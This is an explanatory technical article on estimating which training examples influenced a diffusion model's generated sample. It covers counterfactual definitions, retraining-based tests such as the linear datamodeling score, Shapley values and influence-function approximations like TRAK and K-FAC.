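# Estimating which training examples shaped a generated sample, without gradients or retraining

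## What does it mean for a training example to influence a generated sample?

Training data attribution scores each example in a generative model's training set by its influence on a particular generated sample, called the query. Artists and platforms want these scores to settle credit or payment, developers want them to find the mislabelled or poisoned examples behind a fault, and dataset curators want them to decide which examples to keep. Most of the research concerns diffusion models, the dominant type of generator for images and other media.

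Saying that a training example influenced a generated sample can mean that the two look alike, or that the model would have generated something different without that example. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026), a model trained on 50,000 artworks generated an image whose closest match in the training set was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Anyone asked to name the source would probably have picked that painting. But when Dai and Gifford worked out what the model would have generated had it never seen any of Jones's work, the image was largely unchanged, so the painting had little influence in the second sense. A painting that looks little like the image could still have influenced it in that sense, if the model would have generated a different picture without it.

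Resemblance and influence can also coincide. Dai and Gifford trained a model on only 1,336 artworks. The closest match to one of its outputs was *Man in Prayer*, by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and omitting Campin's work changed that output significantly.

A training image can resemble a generated sample yet have little influence on it, because a diffusion model generates from weights that every training image helped to adjust. If many other paintings show the same hills and the same light, the Jones painting adds little that the rest lack. Dai and Gifford conjecture that large datasets are redundant in this way. An influential image can also look unlike the sample. An earlier preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), found that the most influential training images looked like the generated image when training sets were small, but less so as the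 sets grew. Part of that decline may only mean that no single image in a large set has enough influence for the top rank to be very informative, which is roughly how Dai and Gifford interpret it.

### Counterfactual influence

The stricter meaning of influence is counterfactual: how the output would change if the training data were changed and the model trained again. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, give a formal version. Let S be the training set, θ(S) the weights that result from training on S, and f(q, θ) some measurement of the model's behaviour on the query q. The influence of one example z is then

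influence(z) = f(q, θ(S)) − f(q, θ(S without z)).

An attribution method assigns each training example a number, meant to estimate how much the generated sample would change if the model were trained without that example. Researchers check these numbers by retraining the model, either on random subsets of the training data (the linear datamodeling score, or LDS) or without the top-ranked examples (a removal test).

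What counts as influence depends a good deal on the choice of f. We can generate the image again from the same starting point and compare the two pictures, or we can keep the original image fixed and measure how well each model fits it. The second option takes less compute and gives a single number, but the two can disagree. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, object to the second option because a change in a model's loss need not mean a change in what it generates. The measurement can also cover only part of the output. Georgiev and colleagues attribute a chosen patch of an image or a single step of its generation, while Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, attribute the movement in a video clip separately from its appearance.

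### One example or a group

Removing one example at a time can miss influence. In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) built an image generator from a fixed base model plus one component per data source, so that dropping a component gives exactly the model they would have built without that source. Some sources were invented cartoon-like characters, and the researchers added a near-duplicate "twin" for two of them. When they requested images of the twinned characters with every source present, an automatic judge recognised the character in 75% of the images. Removing one of the pair left the rate at 73% or 76%, depending on which was removed. With both removed, the judge never recognised the character.

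The fixed-image measurement in the same experiment shows why adding up individual scores does not fix this. Removing one twin raised the model's loss on the original image by 0.0047 or 0.0046, depending on the twin. Removing both raised it by 0.013, well above the 0.0093 sum of the individual effects. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for attributing images to whole groups such as an art style, argues that the effects of examples interact because they act through shared representations. It gives this non-additivity as a main reason to measure a group's influence directly.

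Dai and Gifford trained 24 generators on between 256 and 162,770 images and recorded, for each generated image, the largest change that omitting any single unit of data could cause. That maximum shrank as training sets grew, whether the unit was one image, all photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. Each generator is an ensemble of smaller diffusion models trained on overlapping slices of the data, and they omitted a unit by switching off the models trained on it. They found the same decline when they retrained 1,282 ordinary models on small sets of handwritten digits, so it is not a by-product of the ensemble design.

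In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai concludes that a piece of data whose removal changes nothing "didn't affect the output". The twins suggest that this is too strong, because removing either one left the character in place even though the character plainly came from the pair. The ensembles show that often no single image, person or artist was *necessary* for the output, and the paper says that attribution to larger subsets remains possible. It also allows for exceptions at any scale, because even models trained on about a billion images occasionally reproduce one almost exactly.

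### How a diffusion model learns and generates

A diffusion model is a generative model that makes samples by removing noise step by step. Training begins by adding noise. Take a training image x, pick a step t (often out of 1,000), draw random noise ε of the same size as the image, and mix them:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the first steps leave the image nearly intact and the last leave almost pure static. The denoising network receives the mixture xₜ and the step t, along with a prompt in text-to-image models, and outputs a prediction ε̂ of the noise that went in. The training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

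loss(x) = average over t and ε of ‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε‖²

Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss across the dataset. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to predict the noise and remove a little of it. After training, a low loss on noisy copies of an image indicates that the model assigns that image a relatively high likelihood, so many attribution methods use the loss on the query as their measurement f.

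Noise prediction is closely tied to the score function, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy data with respect to the data. At any noisy image, it gives the direction in which to change the pixels so that the result becomes more probable. For an ideal network, as Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, set out,

score(xₜ, t) = −ε̂(xₜ, t) / √(1 − aₜ),

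so a network that predicts the noise also supplies the score, up to a known scaling. (Despite its name, the score function has nothing to do with attribution scores.) Because the score steers every denoising step, Liu and colleagues define an example's influence as the average squared difference between the scores of two models, one trained with the example and one without, at noisy versions of the query. This sidesteps their objection to the loss without requiring a full regeneration.

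Comparing images generated before and after removing a training example makes sense only if the two models would otherwise have produced the same image. Generation starts from random noise, and different noise gives a different image, so researchers reuse the same noise and the same prompt. This helps only if separately trained models turn the same noise into similar images. Diffusion models do, whereas older generators such as GANs and variational autoencoders tend not to. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using a sampler that adds no further randomness. Given the same starting noise, the models produced nearly identical images despite differences in architecture and training procedure.

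This agreement appears in two situations. When the training set is small relative to the model, every model memorises it and reproduces the same training images. When the set is large, the models generate new images and still agree, apparently because they have learned the same underlying distribution. At sizes in between, the agreement weakens, so a before-and-after comparison needs more care. A sensible control is to remove the same number of examples at random. Liu and colleagues did so and found the regenerated images almost indistinguishable from the originals, so a visible change after a targeted removal is good evidence about the removed examples. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) turns this idea into a standard for attribution methods, requiring that a model trained without the truly influential images be unable to generate or represent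 the query.

The agreement between models is also relevant to whether attribution needs a model at all. The method of Zhao and colleagues compares the query with the training images without using the generator, so it assigns the same scores whichever model produced the image. They acknowledge that this sounds paradoxical and describe the result as a principled guess about how the data might have influenced the sample. Their better defence is that the scores held up in experiments across several architectures and training regimes. If most diffusion models trained on a dataset learn nearly the same map from noise to image, they may well share much of their pattern of influence too. Zhao and colleagues also appeal to how people judge provenance by eye, but this is less persuasive as a guide to counterfactual influence, given what happened with the Jones painting.

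### Gradients, forward passes and backward passes

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the CIFAR-10 model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments has 35.7 million of them. A weight gradient has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss on a given example changes as that weight changes.

A forward pass runs an input through the network's layers to get an output, here a noise prediction. A backward pass starts from the loss and works through the layers in reverse to compute the weight gradient. This requires the weights and the intermediate values from the forward pass, so an outsider who can only request images cannot run one. The score function is also a gradient, but with respect to pixels, and a trained network supplies it in a forward pass.

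Weight gradients matter for attribution because of an approximation that Georgiev and colleagues describe. The effect of removing a training example is roughly the change that its removal causes in the weights, multiplied by the sensitivity of the query's measurement to each weight. The sensitivity is a gradient, which one backward pass computes. Finding the exact change in the weights requires retraining, so influence functions estimate it from the training example's own gradient and the curvature of the loss. In Wu and colleagues' version, influence functions estimate how much the output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. This requires gradients for the query and for every training example under consideration.

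### What each family of methods requires

Another way to avoid retraining is unlearning, which fine-tunes the existing model to forget something. Some methods make the model forget the query and then look for the training examples whose loss changes most. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, MUCS. GUDA instead makes the model forget a group of training examples and then measures how much worse the model accounts for the query.

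Three more families of methods avoid backward passes when they attribute a query. Data-only methods compare the query with the training data directly, often using embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together for similar items. Black-box methods send inputs to a trained model and examine its outputs. Distilled methods train a small, fast model to reproduce the rankings of a slow attribution method. In the table, "once" marks work that is done one time and reused for all later queries.

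| Family | Training data | Model outputs | Generator's weights | Forward passes through generator | Backward passes through generator | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes | Query, plus new images or losses | Yes, to train new copies | In training, then for each query | In training | Yes, often many |
| Influence functions | Yes | Query | Yes | Training examples and each query | Training examples and each query | None |
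| Unlearning the query | Yes | Query | Yes | Each query, including over the training set | Each query | None, but fine-tuning for each query |
| Unlearning a group | Yes | Query | Yes | Once per group, then each query | Once per group | None, but fine-tuning once per group |
| Data-only similarity | Yes | Query | No | None | None | None |
| Black-box queries | Candidate examples | Query, plus responses to further inputs | No | Each query, on the owner's machines | None | None |
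| Distilled embeddings | Yes | Query | Yes | Once over the training set, then each query | Once, to teach the small model | None |

Whether a method does its work once or repeats it for every query can matter more than the total amount of work. In GUDA, Murata and colleagues prepare one altered model per group in advance, so each query needs only forward passes through those models. Liu and colleagues' distilled method, TIDE, computes and stores an embedding for every training image once, so each new query needs only a few forward passes and a nearest-neighbour search. MUCS needs no such preparation but fine-tunes the model again for every query. A court examining one disputed image might accept that, but a platform that wants to credit contributors for every image it serves could not. Retraining can also be done in advance or repeated. Models trained on random subsets can serve any number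 of queries, while a removal test needs a new model for each set of examples removed.

Retraining-free methods, which include every family except retraining, produce scores without training new copies of the generator on altered data. Gradient-free methods compute no weight gradients while attributing a query, but the term covers three cases with very different access requirements. Data-only methods use no generative model, so a rights holder with the query and a candidate dataset can run them. Black-box methods use only a model's outputs, so they depend on what its owner lets outsiders request. Distilled embeddings use gradients once, in advance, and only forward passes after that. GUDA also works this way. GUDA and TIDE both require access to the weights, however little computation each later query takes.

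## How does retraining measure true influence, and what does it cost?

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct way to measure an example's influence. It follows the counterfactual definition literally by training one model with the example and one without it, then taking the difference between their results. *Data Shapley* (2019) describes this method as a simple way to value data for supervised learning, but argues that it does not divide credit fairly. Scoring N examples takes N + 1 training runs, or 50,001 for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, though the same models can then serve any number of queries.

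One run per example is rarely enough, though, because training starts from random weights and processes the data in random batches, so two runs on the same dataset produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of possible models only slightly, so researchers need many runs to tell the shift from chance. Suppose the shift is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. Averaging 800 runs with the example and 800 without it would still leave a standard error half the size of the shift, and doing this for every CIFAR-10 image would take about 40 million runs. Earlier researchers had reported that influence functions fail to predict leave-one-out results, but the paper argues that even a good method would match such noisy results poorly.

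### Datamodels and Shapley values

Removing many examples at once yields more information from each retraining run. *Datamodels* (2022) describes a procedure for image classifiers in which researchers train a network on a random subset of the training data and record its output for one target. They repeat this with many random subsets, fit a simple function that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset, and test it on new subsets. If the function is linear, it has one weight per training example, and these weights serve as attribution scores.

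When each subset holds half the data, every run provides information about every example. For any particular image, 10,000 runs produce about 5,000 models trained with it and 5,000 trained without it. But a linear function of 50,000 images has 50,000 weights, and estimating them takes a comparable number of runs unless most of the weights are close to zero. Zhao and colleagues say that retraining-based methods typically need tens of thousands of runs.

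A datamodel weight also differs from a leave-one-out value because it describes an example's average effect when half of the other data is missing. If an image has a near-duplicate, leave-one-out retraining always keeps the duplicate, which can hide the image's effect. About half of the datamodel subsets lack the duplicate, so the image's weight can reflect that effect.

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages over subsets of every size. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Values for Attributing Global Properties of Diffusion Models*, apply it to groups of training images, such as all the works of one artist. For n groups, the value of group i is

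Shapley(i) = (1/n) · Σ [F(S with i) − F(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every collection S of the other groups, F(S) is the measured property of a model trained on S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of collections of that size. The formula therefore averages the effect of adding group i within each size, and then averages across sizes.

Shapley values are appealing for deciding payment because they add up to the difference between the fully trained model and an untrained one, so they divide the whole gain. Groups that contribute equally to every collection get equal values, and a group that never changes anything gets zero. In Murata and colleagues' experiment with twinned cartoon characters, removing both twins raised the loss by 0.013, more than the separate removals combined. If we treat the twins as the only two groups and keep everything else in place, the Shapley formula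 gives each about 0.0065, and together they account for the full increase. The leave-one-out values leave more than a quarter of it unassigned.

Exact Shapley values require training a model on every possible collection, or 2ⁿ models. Lin and colleagues studied one dataset with 20 image classes, which would need 1,048,576 models, and another with 258 artists, which would need more than 10⁷⁷. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) proposed approximation algorithms for this reason in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Lin and colleagues sample collections and fit the values by weighted least squares, but training a single large diffusion model can take hundreds of GPU days, so even a modest sample is impractical. They therefore replace each retraining with a short fine-tuning of a slimmed-down model, using 1,000 steps instead of 20,000 for the image classes. This makes the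 calculation feasible, but the values no longer come purely from retraining.

| Method | Training runs for N examples or n groups |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | N + 1, multiplied by the number of repeats needed to average out noise |
| Datamodel | Chosen by the researcher, typically tens of thousands |
| Exact Shapley value | 2ⁿ |
| Sampled Shapley value | One per sampled collection |

### The linear datamodeling score

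Checking a cheap attribution method takes far fewer retrained models than scoring every example by retraining. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether a method's scores can predict how models trained on random subsets will behave. For a query q, researchers draw M subsets S₁, …, S_M of equal size, train a model on each, and compute

LDS(q) = Spearman correlation, over m = 1, …, M, between Σ score(q, z) for z in Sₘ and F(q, θ(Sₘ)).

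The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of these predictions across subsets with the order of the measured outputs of the models trained on them. It is 1 if the two orderings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Researchers average the correlation over queries, and many papers multiply it by 100.

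Take four training images with scores A = 3, B = 1, C = 0 and D = −1, where a higher score means that the image helps the model to represent the query. Four models, each trained on two of the images, give these losses on the query:

| Subset | Summed score | Predicted rank | Measured loss | Rank by negative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | 0.14 | 3 |
| B, D | 0 | 3 | 0.13 | 2 |
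| C, D | −1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |

The method puts the two middle subsets in the wrong order. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the sum of their squares is 2 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

The ranking uses negative loss because a lower loss means a better fit. Correlating the scores with the loss would give −0.8 for the same predictions. Zhao and colleagues' formula uses the loss as the output, so a method that gives high scores to helpful images needs a sign change to get a positive LDS. Other researchers give positive scores to harmful examples, so the loss needs no sign change. A strongly negative LDS may therefore come from a sign error in an otherwise good method.

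LDS compares only orderings. Adding 1 to every score in the example raises each subset's sum by 2, so the order of the sums doesn't change and the correlation stays at 0.8, even though D no longer has a negative score. A high LDS is therefore no evidence that a score of zero means "no influence", or that an image with twice the score deserves twice the payment.

LDS also evaluates only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that very different patterns of joint influence can reduce to the same individual scores, so LDS cannot distinguish between them. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* objects that neither its own scores nor those of feature matching are meant to be added up. This objection has some force, because each prediction on CIFAR-10 adds up 25,000 scores, nearly all of them for images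 that matter little to the query. A method could rank the right images highest and still get a low LDS because of small errors in the other scores.

### Three protocols and their training runs

Zhao and colleagues calculate LDS from 64 random half-size subsets of the training data. They train three models on each subset with different random seeds, which takes 192 training runs for each of their three datasets. They use the same models for 1,000 held-out real images and 1,000 generated ones, and can reuse them to test any number of attribution methods. Measuring the losses also takes a lot of compute. They estimate each loss by averaging over 1,000 noise levels with three noise samples at each, so evaluating 2,000 images on 192 models takes about 1.15 billion noise predictions.

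A more concrete test is to retrain the model without the supposedly influential images and check whether it can still generate the query. Ideally, researchers would find the set of images whose removal does the most damage, but testing every pair out of 100,000 images would take about five billion models. Instead, they rank the images individually with the attribution method and remove the top-ranked ones. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, removed the top 500, 1,000 and 4,000 images for each of 110 queries from a training set of about 100,000. Each removal needs its own model, so testing one attribution method takes 330 training runs. They compared 14 methods, which implies 4,620 models, not counting the control that removes images at random.

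Wang and colleagues measure the outcome by the increase in the query's loss and by the distance between the original image and one regenerated from the same noise and prompt. The second measure relies on separately trained diffusion models producing similar images from the same noise and prompt, which researchers call seed consistency.

Liu and colleagues reduce the amount of retraining by testing 20 queries at once. They generate the queries, take the top 2% of training images for each, remove all of these images together and retrain once. They repeat this with six seeds, so each method needs six new models per dataset. All the methods share six original models and six random controls, so testing seven methods takes 54 training runs per dataset.

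Liu and colleagues measure how similar each regenerated image is to the original. They then calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a query regenerated after a targeted removal changed more than a control regenerated after a random removal. An AUC of 0.5 means the method did no better than chance, and 1 means every query changed more than every control.

| Test | Images removed | Share of training set | Queries | New models |
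|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDS, Zhao and colleagues | A random half, 64 times | 50% | 2,000 | 192 per dataset, for any number of methods |
| Removal, Zhao and colleagues | Top 1,000 for each query | 20% | 60 | 60 per method and dataset |
| Removal, Wang and colleagues | Top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 for each query | About 0.5%, 1% or 4% | 110 | 330 per method |
| Combined removal, Liu and colleagues | Top 2% for each of 20 queries, together | 21–33% | 20 for each of six seeds | 6 per method and dataset, plus 12 shared |

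All of these experiments use small models or small images. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), LDS and similar tests typically require hundreds or even thousands of retrainings, which is too much computation even for tuning a method's settings. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, but retraining it would have taken too much computation, so they checked their fast method only against the rankings of a slower one.

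### How reliable is the reference?

Random variation between runs affects both kinds of test. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines LDS using a retrained model's output averaged over training randomness, and derives corrections for the noise that remains with only a few runs. Without a correction, noise lowers the score of every method, including a perfect one. If the variance between runs on the same subset equals the variance between subsets, a perfect predictor reaches an ordinary correlation of only 0.71 with single runs. Averaging three seeds, as Zhao and colleagues do, raises the limit to 0.87. An uncorrected LDS of 0.3 could therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it appears.

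Wang and colleagues' removal tests include a random control, which measures the effect of retraining itself. Removing random images increased the query's loss by 0.0035, whether 500, 1,000 or 4,000 were removed. The original model generated the query, so it probably fits the query better than any newly trained model would. With 500 images removed, the most damaging of the 14 methods raised the loss by only 0.0058, so about 60% of its apparent effect would have occurred with random removal. Images regenerated after a random removal also changed, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.79 on a scale where identical images score 1. Because seed consistency is only approximate, these tests need the random control.

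Loss can also be a poor measure of how much the generated image changes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, removing the 4,000 images chosen by an unlearning method called AbU raised the loss by almost the same amount as removing those chosen by a gradient-based method called D-TRAK (0.0098 and 0.0096). But the mean squared difference from the original image was 0.061 for AbU and 0.078 for D-TRAK, compared with 0.041 for random removal, so D-TRAK's choices had nearly twice the effect of AbU's beyond the random control.

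Comparing images directly requires a definition of similarity. Liu and colleagues use four measures: SSIM compares local structure, SSCD is designed to detect copies, LPIPS approximates human perception, and CLIP compares content using embeddings from a model trained on captioned images. One attribution method they tested retrieves the training images closest to the query according to DINO, another image-embedding model. On MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, this method ranked first of seven when they measured the change with CLIP and second to last when they used SSIM. This may be because removing images with similar content mostly changes the content of the regenerated image, which CLIP is designed to measure. Liu and colleagues average the four results, which is a reasonable compromise but not necessarily the correct definition of change.

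Combining the removals also makes the results harder to interpret. If a generated car changes after retraining, images removed for a horse may be partly responsible. The random control removed about 33% of the training set, as expected from twenty random selections of 2%. The attribution methods' lists overlapped more, so they removed between 21% and 32%. On CIFAR-10, the top 2% for one query is 1,000 images, but Liu and colleagues' gradient-based method, TID, removed 15,419 in total, so about 14 of every 15 deleted images were chosen only for other queries.

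The test does not measure whether a method matched the right images to the right query. If we shuffled the 20 lists among the 20 queries, the same images would be removed, so the retrained model and the AUC would be the same. A method could therefore do well by finding images important to the whole batch. The results are still evidence about a method's selections as a whole, since removing more images at random changed the generated images much less, but they are weaker evidence about any single attribution.

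The amount of data removed also matters. When Liu and colleagues increased their distilled method's selection from 1% to 5% per query, its AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.78 to 0.94. On ArtBench-10, a dataset of artworks, CLIP retrieval removed 10,349 distinct images and TID removed 14,231. Some of the difference between their results could come from how many images each method removed rather than how well it chose them. Wang and colleagues' separate removals avoid both problems but require 55 times as many runs per method.

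### One training run or all possible runs?

Averaging over seeds treats randomness as a nuisance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that it should be part of the definition. In distributional attribution, training on a dataset D produces a whole distribution of possible models, and an example's influence is the difference that its removal makes to that distribution:

influence(z) = Δ(distribution of f after training on D, distribution of f after training on D without z).

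The choice of Δ determines which differences count. Mean influence compares the two averages, which is roughly what LDS tests. Variance influence compares how much the results vary between runs. Wasserstein influence measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other, so it responds to changes in both average and spread.

Measuring influence by the change in the average prediction and by Wasserstein distance can pick out different examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small models to fit a curve through a few points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary sharply from run to run, so the neighbour had the largest Wasserstein influence. An artwork could similarly influence an image generator if most models trained with it produced a certain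 picture but only some of those trained without it did. Comparing averages might then understate the artwork's role.

The alternative is to hold the randomness fixed and measure influence in one particular run. Liu and colleagues partly do this by retraining with the same seed and settings as the original model, but removing up to a third of the images still changes the batches. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, came closer with small language models that learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. They saved the model partway through training, continued for 100 steps, and used a gradient-based method to score each block of text seen in those steps. Then they went back to the saved model and repeated the steps with some blocks removed. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows they tested this way, and at least 0.99 in three.

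The scores held only for that run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, so a block that mattered in one run was hardly more likely than any other to matter in the next. Broader patterns were more stable. When the researchers deleted every worked example from a stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of text at random. These experiments covered short windows of training in small language models. Diffusion models may be more consistent, since their images agree closely across runs, but that agreement does not guarantee that the same training examples were responsible.

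The appropriate version depends on who is asking. An artist who objects to a published image wants to know about the single training run that produced the model behind it. A curator choosing data for the next model needs to know the average effect across runs, or how reliably it occurs. "Ground truth" in this field can mean the average loss of models trained on half the data, the change in an image after its top-ranked sources are deleted, or the result of repeating one particular stretch of training. In Wang and colleagues' Stable Diffusion experiments, it means the ranking produced by another attribution method, without retraining. Two methods that both agree well with "ground truth" may therefore have been tested against different measures.

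## How do influence functions avoid retraining, and why are they still expensive?

Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating how quickly the trained model would change if one training example had slightly less weight. Calculus gives this rate from the trained model alone. Extrapolating the rate to zero weight gives an estimate of what retraining without the example would do. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, credit Koh and Liang with bringing it into deep learning in 2017.

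### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the weights θ* that minimise the average loss L(θ) over N examples. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the weights that minimise

L(θ) + ε · ℓ(θ, z),

where ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on z. At a minimum the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so for every small ε

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓ(θ(ε), z) = 0.

Now differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term becomes H · dθ/dε, where the curvature matrix H contains the second derivatives of L. The second term becomes ∇ℓ(θ*, z). Rearranging gives the rate at which the weights move:

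dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z).

Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, and the weights change by about (1/N) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z). Multiplying this by the gradient of the query's loss gives

change in the query's loss ≈ (1/N) · ∇ℓ(θ*, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z).

A positive value means the model would fit the query worse without z, so z is helpful. Zhu and Cangelosi use the opposite sign because they measure the effect of giving z more weight.

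The two gradients show whether z and the query push the weights in similar directions. The inverse curvature matrix accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. The same push from one example moves the weights much further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves sharply.

### Three numbers and their mean

We can check the estimate on a very small model. Suppose the training data are 1, 2 and 6, and the model is a single number θ with loss ½(θ − x)² on each x. The best θ is the mean, 3. The gradient of the loss on 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 6 will change θ by (1/3) × (−3) = −1. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

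The estimate is too small because it uses the loss curvature for the full dataset, and removing 6 also removes a third of that curvature. Statisticians call this share the example's leverage, h. Dividing the estimate by 1 − h corrects the error, giving −1 / (1 − 1/3) = −1.5. The correction is exact for linear models with a squared loss but approximate for neural networks. All three numbers have the same leverage here, so the correction enlarges every estimate by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

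Removing several examples makes the error larger. If we remove both 2 and 6, the formula adds their separate estimates, +1/3 and −1, and predicts a change of −2/3. The true change is −2, because only the 1 remains. Even the exact effects of removing each number alone, +0.5 and −1.5, add up to only −1.

These estimates could still get a perfect linear datamodeling score, because an influence function can rank subsets well while badly underestimating the effect of removing them. For example, when the model is a mean, removing M of N examples changes it by exactly N/(N − M) times the first-order estimate. If each removed subset is half of the data, every estimate is too small by a factor of two, so the predicted order of the subsets is still correct.

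### Millions of gradients and a quadrillion entries

The formula needs a gradient for every training example, and in a diffusion model each gradient is an average over noise levels and random draws of noise. Each combination of example, noise level and draw takes one forward pass and one backward pass. With 100 noise levels and one draw at each, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 require 5 million of each kind of pass.

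Using fewer noise levels saves computation but can make attribution much less accurate. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested several gradient methods on generated CIFAR-10 images with 10 and with 100 noise levels. With 100 levels instead of 10, the LDS (multiplied by 100) rose from 2.2 to 10.3 for TRAK and from 15.2 to 23.7 for DAS, the paper's own method.

The gradients are also large. For a model with 35.7 million weights, storing one averaged gradient per CIFAR-10 image at four bytes per entry would take about 7 terabytes. The curvature matrix is much larger. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so it would have about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up about 5 petabytes. The computation needed to invert a matrix also grows with the cube of its width.

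Iterative methods need only the product of the inverse curvature matrix with one gradient. They can approximate it by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the curvature matrix, which software can do without storing the matrix. But each multiplication takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and Zhu and Cangelosi note that LiSSA, a widely used iterative method, often needs thousands of them.

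Leaving out the curvature avoids the problem but works poorly. When Lin and colleagues simply multiplied the gradients of the query and each training image, they got an LDS of 1.9 on generated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10.3 for TRAK, which includes an approximate curvature matrix.

### Random projection

Practical methods first replace the exact second derivatives with products of first derivatives. The Gauss–Newton matrix does this by treating the network's output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. This matrix is as large as the exact one, so researchers still need a way to shrink it.

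TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2023, shrinks the gradients first. It multiplies each one by a matrix of random numbers, so that every entry of the result is a random mixture of all the original entries. Lin and colleagues reduce 35.7 million entries to 32,768 in this way, about 1,090 times fewer. Products between the shortened gradients stay close to the originals with high probability. If φ(z) is the shortened gradient for z and Φ stacks the shortened gradients of the whole training set, the attribution score is

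φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z),

apart from a factor for the model's error on z, which diffusion versions usually drop. The matrix to invert now has about a billion entries, which a single machine can handle.

Projection distorts the gradients, and Lin and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of entries kept before levelling off. Inverting the matrix is also a problem after projection. Their smaller dataset, CIFAR-2, has only 5,000 training images, so the gradients can span at most 5,000 of the 32,768 dimensions. The matrix has no curvature in the others, so it cannot be inverted. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to every diagonal entry, but researchers have to choose the constant.

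That choice matters a lot for TRAK and for D-TRAK, Zheng and colleagues' variant for diffusion models. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) compared both with their own method, K-FAC influence. The table gives LDS multiplied by 100, first with the best damping they found and second with a default value.

| Method | CIFAR-2, best / default | CIFAR-10, best / default | ArtBench, best / default |
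|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 10.3 / 1.3 | 8.9 / 5.2 | 9.8 / 7.5 |
| D-TRAK | 20.9 / 0.1 | 15.4 / 0.9 | 13.8 / 1.0 |
| K-FAC influence | 26.7 / 26.2 | 22.6 / 20.4 | 16.9 / 16.0 |
| Retraining one model per subset | 50.3 | 41.2 | 21.3 |

Finding the best value requires retraining models, which influence functions are meant to avoid. Someone attributing images from a large commercial model would have to use a default value, and D-TRAK's results with its default are close to chance.

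### Kronecker factors

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) influence uses the structure of the network's layers to shrink the curvature matrix. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's input, a, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, b. Both vectors are much shorter than the full gradient. K-FAC averages the outer products of a with itself into one matrix, A, and those of b with itself into another, B. It then approximates the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of A and B.

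For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full curvature matrix has about 350 billion entries, while A and B together have 1.2 million. Inverting their combination requires only the inverses of A and B. The method also extends to convolution and attention layers, even though they apply the same weights at many positions.

This approximation ignores every interaction between weights in different layers. Within a layer, it replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, as if the inputs had no relation to the output gradients. EK-FAC, a refinement, partly corrects the second error by remeasuring the curvature along each direction that A and B define. On CIFAR-2, it raised the LDS from 20.6 to the 26.7 shown in the table.

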